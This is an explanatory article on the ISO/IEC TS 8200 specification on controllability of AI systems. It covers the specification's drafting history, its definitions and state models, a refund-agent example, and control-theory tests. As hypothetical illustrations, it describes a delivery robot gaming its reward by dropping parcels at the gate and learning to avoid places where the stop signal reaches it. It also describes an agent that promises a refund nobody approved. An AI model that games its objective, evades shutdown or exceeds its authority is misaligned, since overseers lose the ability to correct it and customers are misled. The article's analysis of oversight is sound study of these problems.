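# ISO/IEC TS 8200: the technical specification on controllability of automated AI systems

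## What a technical specification is, and how ISO defined control of AI before 2021

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems*, in April 2024. It is a technical specification on controllability, the property of an AI system that lets a human, or another agent outside the system, intervene in its functioning. Its usefulness to people worried about AI safety depends on whether it covers the goals a system acts on or only intervention in the system's operation. It also depends on whether a regulator or standards committee could use it as the basis for a requirement related to alignment. Alignment is the degree to which the objectives a system acts on match those that its developers, users or society intend.

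The specification is 34 pages long. It covers how to observe an AI system's state and move the system to another state, how to transfer control and what resources that takes, how to handle uncertainty during the transfer, and how to verify and validate the result. Any organisation that develops or uses AI can apply it, at any stage of a system's life. The stated reason for the specification is that some characteristics of AI make its behaviour harder to predict, which puts people at risk and makes controllability important. The document costs 159 Swiss francs in ISO's catalogue, and a free sample includes the contents list and the text through the first part of clause 6.1.

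### Who writes these documents, and what kinds there are

The members of ISO and IEC are national bodies, such as the British Standards Institution (BSI) and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which take part in drafting through technical committees. Because both organisations work on information technology, they run a joint committee for it, JTC 1. Its subcommittee for artificial intelligence, SC 42, prepared TS 8200. The cover of the final draft, ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2023), lists the subcommittee's working group 3 and gives ANSI as the secretariat.

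"TS" stands for technical specification, which ISO publishes when the technology is still developing or its members cannot yet agree on an International Standard. An International Standard, ISO's core product, provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for an activity, on which the members have agreed. ISO publishes technical specifications for immediate use and to collect feedback, intending that they may later become International Standards. A technical report sets no requirements and only provides information, such as survey data, experimental results or an account of the state of the art.

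A technical report discussed controllability in 2020, an International Standard defined it in 2022, and the technical specification followed in 2024, though one might expect a specification to come before a standard. TS 8200 is still a specification, which its makers issued expecting to learn from its use. ISO's catalogue gives its status as "International Standard published", but that is the name of a stage in ISO's procedure (code 60.60) and doesn't indicate the type of document.

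### "Shall", "should" and "can"

The editorial rules for ISO and IEC documents, the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 2, give auxiliary verbs fixed meanings. "Shall" marks a requirement that anyone claiming to conform to the document must meet. "Should" marks a recommendation, which a developer may have good reasons not to follow. "Can" only states that something is possible. An auditor can therefore fail a product for not meeting a "shall" statement, but can at most question a departure from a "should" statement and has nothing to check in a "can" statement.

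ISO/IEC describes TS 8200 in its introduction as primarily guidance, and clauses 1 to 5 contain no "shall". Developers *should* identify the target states of a system during design, the states of a system *should* be observable by qualified people, and stakeholders *can* consider the cost of a transfer of control. The contents list does include a clause 7.2 titled "Requirements on controllability of AI systems", but the free sample ends before it. Requirements also come from clause 2, which lists the AI vocabulary ISO/IEC 22989 and the machine-learning framework ISO/IEC 23053 as normative references. This means that some or all of their content counts as requirements of TS 8200 itself, so anyone who builds on the specification also has to adopt the definitions it inherits from them.

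ISO and IEC standards are voluntary, so even a provision worded with "shall" binds nobody by itself, and a company that ignores TS 8200 breaks no rule unless something else requires compliance. A legislature can cite a standard in a law, a buyer can write it into a contract, or a certification scheme can require it for a certificate. Independent bodies issue the certificates, since ISO does not certify anything. Following a standard does not settle a company's legal position either. In the notice at the front of *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), the British edition of the vocabulary, BSI gives no warranty and warns that compliance confers no immunity from legal obligations.

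A contract or a law can also make recommendations binding. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system, for example, could require the supplier to follow the recommendations in clause 5.2 of TS 8200, and the supplier would then have to treat each "should" as a "shall". The opening clauses contain few requirements of their own, so someone else has to decide which recommendations to make mandatory.

Official adoption of a standard can look like a legal duty without being one. SIST's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2023), the Slovenian edition of the same vocabulary, records how this went in Europe. The European standards body CEN approved the text unchanged on 26 June 2023, and the national standards organisations of 34 countries then had until December to adopt it and withdraw any national standard that conflicted with it. The duty fell on the standards organisations. A software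 firm in Ljubljana was as free as before to use other words. (Harmonised standards under the EU AI Act, which carry a presumption of conformity with the law, need a further step by the European Commission.)

### The definitions that TS 8200 inherits

Engineers used the word "controllability" in several incompatible senses long before SC 42 existed. In control engineering, it is a mathematical property, the ability to bring a system to the origin or to an arbitrary state, according to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026). The same paper quotes an ISO ergonomics standard that treats controllability as a property of the user interface, meaning that the user keeps control of the interaction, including its speed and sequence. In ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, controllability is the ability to avoid a specified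 harm through the driver's timely reactions, graded in four classes from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult or uncontrollable). *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) argues that this definition presupposes an attentive driver and so cannot apply directly to cars that drive without one.

ISO/IEC TR 24028, SC 42's 2020 technical report on the trustworthiness of AI, instead treats controllability as a property that helps people to trust a system. Developers achieve it by providing mechanisms through which an operator can take over control from the AI system. ISO/IEC TS 8200 notes in clause 5.1 that the report does not define the term, and states that it uses the word in the same sense.

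TS 8200 takes its definition of controllability from the vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), which defines it as a property that allows a human or another external agent to intervene in the system's functioning. The vocabulary was still a draft when work on TS 8200 began. The project history in AI Standards Hub's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) starts on 11 August 2021, and the proposal cites the vocabulary as a draft International Standard.

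This definition is broader than the one for cars because the agent who intervenes need not be a driver, or even a person. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of risks from general-purpose AI, lists the possible agents: one or more humans, a weaker but reliable AI system with occasional human review, or a program that checks actions against fixed rules. The definition is also weaker. Under ISO 26262, a car is controllable to the extent that the driver can react soon enough to prevent harm. The definition in ISO/IEC 22989 mentions neither harm nor time, so an AI system can be controllable even if the intervention comes too late to help.

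The vocabulary defines an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs "for a given set of human-defined objectives". It defines a *heteronomous* system as one "operating under the constraint of external intervention, control or oversight", and an *autonomous* system as one that can modify its intended domain of use or its goal without such constraint. This definition of autonomy is much stricter than everyday usage, which counts any driverless car as autonomous, and stricter than most academic usage.

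The vocabulary also contains a scale of automation, and a delivery robot that carries parcels along the pavement can illustrate the steps that *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* takes from it:

- No automation: a remote operator drives the robot the whole way.
- Partial automation: the robot steers and brakes on its own, but the operator stays in control of the trip.
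- Conditional automation: the robot drives for a sustained stretch, and the operator stands ready to take over.
- High automation: the robot completes parts of its round without outside intervention.
- Full automation: it completes the entire round that way.

Even at full automation, the robot is not autonomous as the vocabulary defines the word, because it cannot change its own task from delivering parcels to something else without supervision.

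This scale measures how much a system does alone, which is a separate matter from how easily someone can step in, so the most automated systems are not necessarily the least controllable. A fully automated robot with a good stop button may be easier to control than a partially automated one whose radio link fails behind tall buildings. Clause 5.1 of TS 8200 accordingly treats controllability as important whatever the level of automation. The introduction, however, comes close to equating the two when it refers to "the degree of external control or controllability". It also describes heteronomous systems as ranging from no external control to direct control, which is odd because such systems are by definition under some external constraint. Perhaps "no external control" means that nobody happens to be exercising control at the time.

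### Stopping a robot and correcting its objective

Suppose the company running the robot wants parcels to reach the customer's door, but the developer trained the robot on a score that rises whenever a parcel leaves the compartment. The robot soon starts dropping parcels at the garden gate, which is quicker. An operator watching through the camera can stop it at the gate and drive it up the path. This is operational intervention, which means observing, stopping, overriding or redirecting what a system is doing. It corrects that delivery, but the robot drops the next parcel at the gate again because the score has not changed.

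Goal-level control is setting, checking or correcting the objectives that a system acts on. Here, someone would compare the way the robot is scored with what the company wants, change the scoring, retrain the robot and test whether it now goes to the door. Goal-level control also covers the robot's tendency to accept correction. If the robot loses points each time it is halted, training might lead it to prefer streets with poor reception, where the stop signal does not arrive, and the fault in the objective would then make the stop button less reliable too.

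Neither kind of control replaces the other. A robot with a flawless objective can still roll towards a canal because of a broken sensor, and its operator then needs a way to stop it. An operator can also halt a machine without understanding why it misbehaves, which is probably why standards bodies began with operational intervention. ISO/IEC TS 8200 makes a related point in clause 5.1, stating that controllability can be important for systems whose techniques do not allow full explanation or verifiable behaviour. Nobody knows how to identify a large neural network's objective as confidently as a technician can test a switch.

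The switch helps only if somebody notices when to use it. TS 8200 takes its definition of the verb "control" from ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, a 2017 vocabulary for systems and software engineering. To control a system is to monitor its output, compare it with the expected output, and correct the system when the two differ. In the garden gate example, the log shows "parcel delivered", which is what the company expects, so an operator who relies on the log finds no difference and corrects nothing. This kind of control depends on the expected output capturing what people want, so a mistake about goals can go uncorrected.

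A similar distinction appeared earlier in the debate on weapons and vehicles. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) examines how US authorities turned the idea of human control into rules. It separates direct control, such as an operator's ability to override a machine's decision, from indirect control, the trust that people can place in the machine's performance. Indirect control comes from design and testing before use. It is broader than goal-level control, since a weapon can perform badly for reasons unrelated to its objective, but both depend on what people do before the system operates. The paper quotes a US delegation to the international talks on autonomous weapons, which argued that an operator might control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise little judgment if he only presses a button by reflex to approve the strikes the system recommends.

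## 2021 to 2024: from proposal to published text

TS 8200 started as SC 42 document N 890, a proposal for new work that BSI posted online for comment. The proposal, ISO/IEC's *Information technology -- Artificial intelligence -- Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems*, consists of a scope and a six-point justification. The published scope is nearly the same as the proposed one. It has the same four areas, from observing a system's state to verification and validation, and the only notable edit replaced "defines" with "specifies". Neither version includes the objectives of an AI system among the four areas.

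The project's records begin on 11 August 2021, and ISO/IEC had until 11 August 2024 to finish it. The work went to working group 3, which the German standards institute DIN lists as SC 42's group on trustworthiness. AI Standards Hub dates the draft stage from 29 October 2023, more than two years after the first recorded date. The drafting produced a committee draft, the version that a committee sends to its national members for comments.

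Editors then corrected the final draft, and the date on its cover moved from 10 October to 11 December 2023. According to the cover of the ballot version, national bodies could vote from 26 December 2023 to 20 February 2024. ISO/IEC published the specification on 10 April 2024, four months ahead of the deadline.

The ballot cover also includes a notice that reviewers may have to consider whether national regulations could refer to a draft, besides judging whether it suits industry and users. The notice is general and worded for draft International Standards, so it is not evidence that SC 42 had a particular law in mind, but it did inform voters that a regulator might cite what they approved.

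### Who wrote it

There seems to be no public record of who proposed the project, who edited it or how the members voted. Publication implies that the draft passed, but it doesn't show the margin or who objected.

The best available evidence suggests that China led the work on TS 8200. *The Plenary Meeting of SAC/TC28/SC42 Artificial Intelligence* (2023), published by SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standardisation for Europe's standards bodies, describes a meeting in Xi'an of China's counterpart to SC 42. It lists six SC 42 projects in which China played the leading role, 12% of the total, and TS 8200 was one of the four still in progress. SESEC's *Brief introduction to the Basic Standards Working Group* includes the specification in the current work of a Chinese group led by the country's electronics standardisation institute, with deputy leaders from Tsinghua University and the telecoms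 company ZTE.

A "leading role" could mean that China submitted the proposal, supplied the editor, or both. It doesn't mean that Chinese experts wrote the text alone, since other national bodies could comment and vote, and the American body, ANSI, held the secretariat. The number of experts a country registers is also weak evidence of authorship. At the Xi'an meeting, the Chinese secretariat announced a plan to remove 42 of its 85 registered SC 42 experts because they were inactive.

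### What changed between the proposal and the introduction

The proposal's six points became the introduction of the published document, in places sentence by sentence. Most of the edits weaken a verb or remove a condition.

| Subject | Proposal | Published introduction |
|---|---|---|
| What control is for | Guiding systems "to behave as intended and within functional safety limits" | Guiding systems, with no aim stated |
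| Key points for observing and changing a system's state | "should be identified" | "are identified" |
| Points where control can pass | "should be considered" | "can be considered" |
| Ease of transfer | "should be easily executable", within reasonable limits | "Ideally" occurs within reasonable limits |
| Cost of transfer | Stakeholders "consider" it | Stakeholders "can consider" it |
| Effectiveness | "needs to be tested" | "can be tested" |

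All six changes were already present in ISO/IEC's final draft of December 2023, so they predate the ballot. Neither version explains them.

The text lost less force than the table may suggest. A proposal is an argument for starting a project, so "should" in it never had the status of a recommendation to developers. The wording could have become a recommendation if the drafters had carried it over unchanged, but the published text that replaced it mostly describes possibilities.

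The first row matters most to readers interested in a system's goals. Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on its protective systems working correctly, such as a circuit that cuts the delivery robot's motor when its bumper touches something. A functional safety limit would have provided an external standard for judging control. For instance, an engineer could check whether an intervention keeps the robot below the speed at which it would injure a pedestrian. "Behave as intended" was a broader aim, and the closest the proposal came to mentioning what people want from a system.

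In the published version the sentence ends at "various levels of automation", and the next begins "This can be satisfied", but "this" no longer refers to anything. Both ideas still appear in the body of the document. Clause 3 defines functional safety, and according to clause 5.1, controllability can enhance it. Clause 5.1 also describes an external agent who ensures that the system "behaves as expected". The proposal had treated functional safety as a limit for the controlled system to stay within, but the published text treats it as a possible benefit of controllability. SC 42 is also preparing a separate specification on functional safety, TS 22440, which may be more useful to a regulator looking for limits. ISO listed its first part, "Requirements", as a committee draft in June 2026.

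The edit to the transfer points goes further than the change from "should" to "can". The proposal referred to the points where transfer "has to be enabled", which implies that a system must allow a takeover somewhere and that its developer has to work out where. The published text changed this to "is enabled", so it is optional for the robot's makers to consider whether an operator can take over halfway across a road, whereas the proposal recommended that they decide this.

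Some of the recommendations dropped from the introduction appear in later clauses. Clause 5.3.1 recommends that developers identify the states a system should be able to reach, and that they verify and validate the transitions to those states. Clause 5.1 recommends that stakeholders consider and practise controllability when a system can affect users, the environment or society. But clauses 1 to 5 do not recommend that a transfer of control be easy or that developers consider where it can take place. Such a recommendation would most likely be in clause 6.5, "Transfer of control", which is outside the free sample. Neither the proposal nor the introduction gives a figure for "reasonable" time, so a regulator who wanted a prompt handover would have to set the time limit.

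### Edits that widened the text

The proposal mentioned risks only to "end-users". ISO/IEC's published introduction refers to "users and other persons", which includes a pedestrian whom a robot might hit. This change was still incomplete in the December draft, where the sentence on risks covered other people but the sentence on safety covered only users.

The drafters also cut the word "wrong" from the description of the danger, which in the proposal was a system taking wrong decisions without outside control or oversight. In the published text, any decision or action taken without such control or oversight can have unwanted consequences. The new wording suits cases in which nobody has noticed the mistake, such as the parcels at the garden gate that were logged as delivered. In a smaller edit, the drafters added that careful design should "remove" uncertainty during a transfer where possible,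 as well as minimise or mitigate it.

The published introduction is also less specific about what makes AI behaviour uncertain. The proposal gave deep neural networks and the lack of a full explanation as examples, but the introduction mentions only "some characteristics of AI systems". Clause 5.3.1 does mention deep learning, as a reason why developers may never identify all of a system's states.

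Two sentences have no counterpart in the proposal. In the first, the controller is a human or another external agent. In the second, ISO/IEC states that the document describes features of controllability but "does not presuppose who or what is in charge of the controlling". The December draft had "predetermine" instead of "presuppose", so the final wording rules out even an assumption about who the controller is.

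The proposal already allowed for machine controllers with the phrase "another external agent", but these sentences make it clear that the specification is neutral on whether the controller is a person or a machine. A legislator who wants a person in charge will therefore have to say so in the law.

### Adoption, review and revision

Sweden adopted the specification within two months, when the Swedish standards institute SIS approved an identical version, SIS-ISO/IEC TS 8200:2024, on 29 May 2024. Canada adopted the same first edition in 2026 as CSA ISO/IEC TS 8200:2026. In Britain, BSI lists the specification as PD ISO/IEC TS 8200:2024 under its AI committee, ART/1.

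Russia approved a preliminary national standard, PNST 837-2023, before the international specification was published. Its catalogue entry, Gostinfo's *Искусственный интеллект. Управляемость автоматизированных систем искусственного интеллекта* (2023), gives the committee draft as the source text. A centre at Moscow State University and an institute for the development of the information society prepared the Russian version. An order dated 15 November 2023 approved it, and it took effect on 1 January 2024, during the international ballot. It expires on 1 January 2027. SC 42 edited the text after the committee draft, so a Russian company that follows the standard is working from an earlier version.

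The Russian summary also reveals an ambiguity in the English. For "control transfer", the translators wrote *upravlenie ili kontrol*, "steering or checking", because Russian has separate words for the two. English "control" covers both, as does the definition in TS 8200. The difference matters in practice because a company could hand over the job of watching a robot to one person and leave the steering with another.

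China's position is less clear. SESEC reported in 2023 that the national standards administration wanted, in principle, to convert every suitable SC 42 standard into a Chinese one. It described one conversion as imminent, that of ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems.

No revision of TS 8200 was on record by summer 2026. ISO's catalogue still listed the first edition as "published" in July, and BSI listed it as "Current". ISO's procedures call for a review of a technical specification after three years, so the first review is due in 2027. Members can then confirm the document, revise it, turn it into an International Standard or withdraw it.

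SC 42 is developing another specification, TS 4213, into a full standard, but it has no such project for controllability. TS 4213 covers how to measure the classification performance of machine-learning systems, and it was on the same Chinese group's list of work as TS 8200. In SC 42's programme of June 2026, ISO marks TS 4213 for revision and lists a draft International Standard under the same number that also covers regression, clustering and recommendation.

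An edit made between the December draft and publication allows parts of TS 8200 to change without a revision. The draft cited the 2022 editions of both the AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, and the machine-learning framework, ISO/IEC 23053. In the published clause 2, only the reference to the vocabulary still has a date. An undated reference means the latest edition with all its amendments, while a dated one stays fixed. SC 42 is drafting amendments on generative AI to both documents. Once published, the framework amendment will apply to TS 8200 automatically, but the amendment to the vocabulary, from which TS 8200 takes its definition of controllability, will not apply until SC 42 updates the reference.

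## The 2024 text: system states and the two conditions for controllability

Clause 5 of TS 8200 gives two conditions for an AI system to be controllable. The system must be able to represent its states to a controller so that the controller can control it. It must also be able to accept and execute the controller's instructions, and executing them must change its state.

A system can meet one condition and fail the other. A trading program that carries out every command but displays no figures fails the first, because the controller can't tell which command to give. A program with a detailed dashboard but a broken stop command fails the second. The wording of the first condition is partly circular, since it explains controllability by whether "the controller can control the system", and developers can't work out from it how much information the system must display.

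Clause 5.1 treats a controllable AI system as two connected systems, one that does the AI work and one that provides control. The control system counts as the external agent, because under this definition an AI system does not control itself. This seems to let a company make a purchased model controllable without changing it, for instance by adding a program that can hold back payments the model initiates. ISO/IEC also distinguishes controllability from "user controllability", a term in its AI quality standard, ISO/IEC 25059, that emphasises the interface. TS 8200 deals more with the functions behind the interface, such as the code that halts the system when someone presses a stop button.

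### What counts as a state

A state is one of several stages or phases of a system's operation, represented by internal parameters and observable characteristics. Parameters often vary continuously. The delivery robot's speed, for example, can take any value up to its maximum. Clause 5.2 describes states as a mapping from this continuous space to a discrete one. The robot's designer might label every speed below 0.1 km/h "stopped", speeds from 0.1 to 6 km/h "walking pace" and anything higher "too fast". An operator can then follow three labels instead of constantly changing numbers, but can't see differences between speeds that share a label.

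ISO/IEC makes four recommendations for designing states:

- Each state means something to the system's business logic.
- It lasts long enough for people to test it and perform operations on it.
- Qualified people can observe it by technical means, such as logs, debugging tools or breakpoints, where a programmer halts the program to inspect it.
- A defined set of operations leads into it.

A state that only a programmer with a debugger can see would satisfy the third recommendation, even if the operator on duty could not see it. The fourth covers entering a state, but none of the four covers leaving one, so a developer could follow them all and still build a system that gets stuck.

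### Safe states and working states

A *safe state* neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control, and every other state is an *unsafe state*. Uncertain states count as unsafe, so the developer has to show that a state is safe. ISO/IEC TS 8200 also divides states by whether the system is operating as specified, and allows any other grouping that helps with operation, testing or maintenance.

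Safety and correct operation are independent. In the specification's example, an AI system that evaluates credit applications wrongly predicts that an applicant will not repay, so it blocks a loan that should have gone through. The system has failed to operate as specified, but according to ISO/IEC that does not put it in an unsafe state. A system can also be unsafe while working as specified, as when a delivery robot designed to travel at 10 km/h does so through a crowd.

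The credit example fits the definition of a safe state poorly. A wrongly refused loan is an unwanted consequence for the applicant, and perhaps for the bank. The example works only if "unwanted" means something narrower, such as physical harm or a risk that the bank has chosen to guard against. Clauses 1 to 5 do not specify whose wishes count, so a regulator using the definition would have to list the consequences it covers.

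An *out of control state* is an unsafe state in which the system cannot listen for or execute feasible control instructions. The specification lists interrupted communication, system defects, limited resources and security problems among the causes. The word "feasible" excludes impossible instructions, so a robot is not out of control just because it cannot stop within a centimetre. But if the developer decides what is feasible, a system with very few working commands might never count as out of control.

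### A worked example: the refund agent

Suppose an online shop uses a language-model agent to handle refund claims one at a time. The agent reads the customer's message, checks the order and either rejects the claim or pays it. It can pay up to €100 by itself, and a supervisor has to approve anything above that. The supervisor is the controller, and the shop's developers have defined six states.

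| State | What triggers the change | Next state | Type of trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | A claim arrives | Reviewing | External event |
| Reviewing | The agent rejects the claim | Waiting | Automated |
| Reviewing | The agent accepts a claim of up to €100 | Paying | Automated |
| Reviewing | The agent accepts a claim above €100 | Awaiting approval | Automated |
| Awaiting approval | The supervisor approves and the account holds enough money | Paying | External control |
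| Awaiting approval | The supervisor refuses | Waiting | External control |
| Paying | The bank confirms the payment | Waiting | External event |
| Paying | The bank rejects the payment | The state before Paying | External event |
| Paying | The bank does not answer within a minute | Payment unconfirmed | Automated |
| Payment unconfirmed | The supervisor checks with the bank and records the outcome | Waiting | External control |
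| Waiting, Reviewing or Awaiting approval | The supervisor pauses the agent | Paused | External control |
| Paused | The supervisor resumes work | The state before Paused | External control |

The table describes a *finite state machine*, a model with a finite number of states and transitions between them. Clause 3 of TS 8200 defines the term, although clause 5 doesn't use it. The three types of trigger come from clause 5.3.2.

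Clause 6.1 lists three ways for a controller to observe a system: calling a function that returns values on demand, receiving signals from the system, and watching its physical behaviour. The refund supervisor can use only the first two. She can look up any claim, and the agent alerts her when it enters Awaiting approval or Payment unconfirmed. Her screen shows the claim number, the state, the amount and the agent's written reason, but not the computation inside the language model. During Reviewing, she therefore cannot tell whether the agent is about to judge a claim correctly or misread it.

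The "Payment unconfirmed" state is unsafe because it is uncertain, even if the bank turns out to have paid correctly almost every time. If the connection to the supervisor's screen fails while the agent is reviewing claims, the agent goes out of control. It keeps paying small refunds and cannot receive the command to pause. In the "Paying" state, by contrast, a pause has no effect because the bank already has the order, so pausing is arguably no longer a feasible instruction.

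### How a system changes state

The *target* of state transitions is a finite subset of the system's possible states that stakeholders find acceptable according to a set of requirements. For the refund agent, the target would include Waiting and Paused but not Payment unconfirmed.

A condition for a transition can be sufficient or necessary. A sufficient condition causes the transition by itself, as the supervisor's pause command does during Reviewing. A necessary condition must hold but does not guarantee the transition. For claims above €100, payment requires the supervisor's approval, but the shop's account must also hold enough money. Confusing the two kinds of condition could be dangerous in a stop command, because the supervisor may think that pressing "pause" stops the agent when it only permits the agent to pause after finishing its current task.

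ISO/IEC divides the transition into up to two subprocesses, *launching* and *adaptation*. Launching consists of the internal operations that follow the trigger. For example, when the supervisor approves a refund, the agent reserves the money, sends the order to the bank and writes a log entry. Launching can be too brief to capture or even record, so a supervisor who spots a mistake a second after approving is probably too late to stop the payment. The developers could add a state in which approved refunds wait for 30 seconds. This would also follow the recommendation that a state should last long enough for people to act on it.

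Adaptation happens when the system's surroundings react to the change and the system has to adjust. In the specification's example, an automated car accelerates from low to high speed. Air resistance and running stability change, and subsystems such as the electronic stability program adjust their parameters until the car reaches the target speed. Until then the car is unstable, meaning that its parameters are still changing. Many transitions need no adaptation, including most of the refund agent's.

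If a transition fails, configured operations such as a reset can guide the system back to its original state, where it stays or tries again. For example, when the bank rejects a payment because the account number is wrong, the agent returns to the state before Paying. Returning takes time and other resources. It also relies on the original state still being suitable, which is a reasonable assumption for a refund claim but less so for a car that fails to change lanes and returns to a lane where traffic has stopped.

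According to clause 5.3.5, some changes to a system's environment, or to the objects it works on, cannot be undone. For example, once the bank has paid €80 to the wrong customer and the customer has spent it, the supervisor can return the agent to Waiting, but that does not recover the money. The shop can ask for it back, though the customer may not return it. ISO/IEC recommends considering such effects carefully in domains "such as material processing and manufacturing". Both examples are physical, but payments and messages sent by software agents deserve the same care.

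Two other definitions in clause 3 could help here, although clause 5 does not apply them. An *atomic operation* is certain to be either performed or not performed, and a *transaction* is a set of related operations with four properties, one of which is atomicity. If the shop's developers put the deduction from its refund budget and the matching log entry in a single transaction, a crash could not leave one without the other. This would keep the records consistent but could not reverse a payment to the wrong person.

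### States that nobody listed

ISO/IEC acknowledges in clause 5.3.1 that developers may never identify all the states of a deep-learning system, because nobody can fully determine the model's possible outputs in advance.

For example, suppose the refund agent, during Reviewing, writes to a customer to ask for a photograph of a broken lamp and adds, "We will refund your €240 this week." The supervisor has not approved the refund, and her screen still displays Reviewing, which is correct according to the table, but the shop has now promised the customer a refund. Nobody listed "refund promised but not approved" as a state because the developers thought of the agent's messages as requests for information.

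This failure affects both conditions for controllability. The system can't represent a state that has no name, and the supervisor has no command for withdrawing a promise. After the incident, the developers can add the state and a filter that holds back messages mentioning payment, but they can't know how many similar states are still missing.

Clause 5 doesn't resolve this problem. Since uncertain states count as unsafe, a strict reader could conclude that a deep-learning system can never be proven to be in a safe state. A more practical reading is that developers should check the states they know about and keep looking for others. The clause makes no recommendation about what a system should do when it enters an unidentified state. One possible default is to pause the refund agent whenever its behaviour matches none of the listed states, but this would require a monitor that recognises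 the mismatch.

### How control theory tests controllability

Control engineers have a mathematical test for a simpler class of systems. Suppose that a system's state at time *t* is a list of numbers, *x*(*t*), and that the controller chooses an input *u*(*t*) at each step. In a linear system whose rules do not change over time, the next state is

*x*(*t*+1) = *Ax*(*t*) + *Bu*(*t*).

The matrix *A* describes how the state evolves by itself, and *B* describes how the input affects it. The system is controllable if the controller can move it from any state to any other by choosing suitable inputs.

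If a system with two state variables and one input starts at zero, its state is *Bu*(0) after one step and *ABu*(0) + *Bu*(1) after two. In two steps, the controller can reach any combination of *B* and *AB*. These combinations cover the whole plane unless *B* and *AB* lie on one line, in which case the system can never leave that line. The test for controllability, named after the engineer Rudolf Kalman, is whether the matrix [*B AB*] has rank 2, meaning that its columns are independent. *Controllability and Observability of LTI Systems* (Żak, 2010), a set of university lecture notes, proves the general version for *n* variables, where [*B AB* … *A*ⁿ⁻¹*B*] must have rank *n*.

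Two heated rooms illustrate the test. Let the state be how many degrees warmer each room is than the air outside. In an hour without heating, the first room keeps 90% of its extra warmth and the second keeps 50%, so *A* = diag(0.9, 0.5). A single machine can heat or cool.

If the machine serves only the first room, *B* = (1, 0) and *AB* = (0.9, 0). Both vectors lie on the same line, so the rank is 1 and the system is not controllable. The second room loses half its extra warmth every hour whatever the controller does. It settles at the outside temperature by itself, so the lack of control may be harmless. Engineers call such a system *stabilizable*.

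If the machine serves both rooms equally, *B* = (1, 1) and *AB* = (0.9, 0.5). These point in different directions, so the rank is 2 and the system passes. One machine can control both rooms because they lose heat at different rates. To make the first room one degree warmer than outside and leave the second at the outside temperature, the controller heats both rooms by 2.5 degrees in the first hour and cools them by 1.25 degrees in the next. The first room ends at 2.25 − 1.25 = 1, and the second at 1.25 − 1.25 = 0. If both rooms kept 50% of their warmth, *AB* would be (0.5, 0.5) and the system would fail the test, because the machine would always change both temperatures by the same amount.

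A system can pass the test even if the controller can't keep it where she wants it. To hold the rooms at 1 and 0, the machine would have to add 0.1 degrees to the first room each hour and nothing to the second, which it can't do because it always treats them alike. TS 8200 is stronger on this point because clause 5.3.1 recommends that states be stable enough to meet the requirements for control and observation, especially in systems controlled by humans.

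Definitions also vary within control theory. For Żak, a system is *reachable* if inputs can take it from zero to any state, and *controllable* if inputs can bring it from any state to zero. The two properties are equivalent when *A* is invertible, as it is for the heated rooms. Otherwise, a system can be controllable without being reachable. Żak gives an example of a system that always falls to zero within two steps without any input, so it is controllable, but its input cannot take it to most states.

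The first condition in TS 8200 also has a mathematical counterpart, *observability*, which means that someone who knows the inputs and outputs can work out the state. A thermometer in the first room gives no information about the second. But the controller can work out both temperatures from two readings of a meter that displays their sum, because the two parts of the sum fade at different rates.

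Clauses 1 to 5 of TS 8200 contain no such test. The contents list includes clause 7.3, "Controllability levels of AI systems", and clause 9.1.3, "Functional testing for controllability", but the free sample contains neither. Clause 5.4 distinguishes closed-loop systems from open-loop systems. A closed-loop system, such as an air conditioner, feeds its output back into its input, while an open-loop system, such as a television, only follows commands. The clause treats both types alike and requires no particular method for observing states.

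### A test for systems with discrete states

The refund agent moves between named states, so the rank test does not apply to it. Supervisory control theory, which treats a system's behaviour as sequences of events, is a closer match. In this theory, a supervisor is a rule or program that monitors events and restricts which can happen next. *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026) explains that a supervisor can disable controllable events but not uncontrollable ones.

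Engineers first specify which sequences of events to permit. Their specification is *controllable* if, whenever an uncontrollable event can follow a permitted sequence, the resulting sequence is also permitted. *Active prognosis and diagnosis of modular discrete-event systems* (2025) gives this condition as M̄Σ_uc ∩ L(G) ⊆ M̄, where M̄ contains the permitted sequences and all their beginnings, Σ_uc contains the uncontrollable events, and L(G) contains every sequence of events the system could produce.

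For the refund agent, "never pay more than €100 without approval" passes because a program can block the payment order. "Never end up with an unconfirmed payment" fails as long as the specification permits payments, because nobody at the shop can ensure that the bank responds to an order.

The specification must also be *observable*, meaning the supervisor never has to treat two histories differently when they look the same. Suppose the shop wants to prevent double refunds, but staff who make refunds by telephone don't enter them in the agent's log. In the log, a customer who was refunded by telephone looks the same as one who hasn't been refunded, so no rule based on the log can block a refund to the first and allow one to the second.

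A supervisor that produces exactly the specified behaviour exists if and only if the specification is both controllable and observable. These requirements resemble the two conditions in TS 8200, but engineers can check them. The check covers only the events the developers listed, so if they left out "the agent promises a refund", the refund agent could pass and still promise one.

### Formal controllability of generative models

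Researchers have tried to extend these ideas to generative models, which have too many possible outputs to list. According to *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025), Soatto and colleagues proved in 2023 that language models are controllable "in the space of meanings", but only under idealised assumptions, including that training had given the model sound semantics.

The Mamba language models update a hidden state with an equation of the same type as the one for the heated rooms above, except that the matrices change with each word or word fragment the model reads. The rank test for fixed matrices therefore doesn't apply directly. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (Mabrok and Zafari, 2025) instead calculates an "Influence Score" for how strongly each fragment affects later states and outputs. In three Mamba models, recent fragments had more influence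 than earlier ones. The score doesn't establish whether an operator can obtain a particular output.

The results an operator can get depend on the means of control. The survey *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) lists three: optimising the input, editing the model's parameters, and intervening in its activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) applies linear control theory to the last method, called activation steering, by approximating the model as a linear system whose matrices vary.

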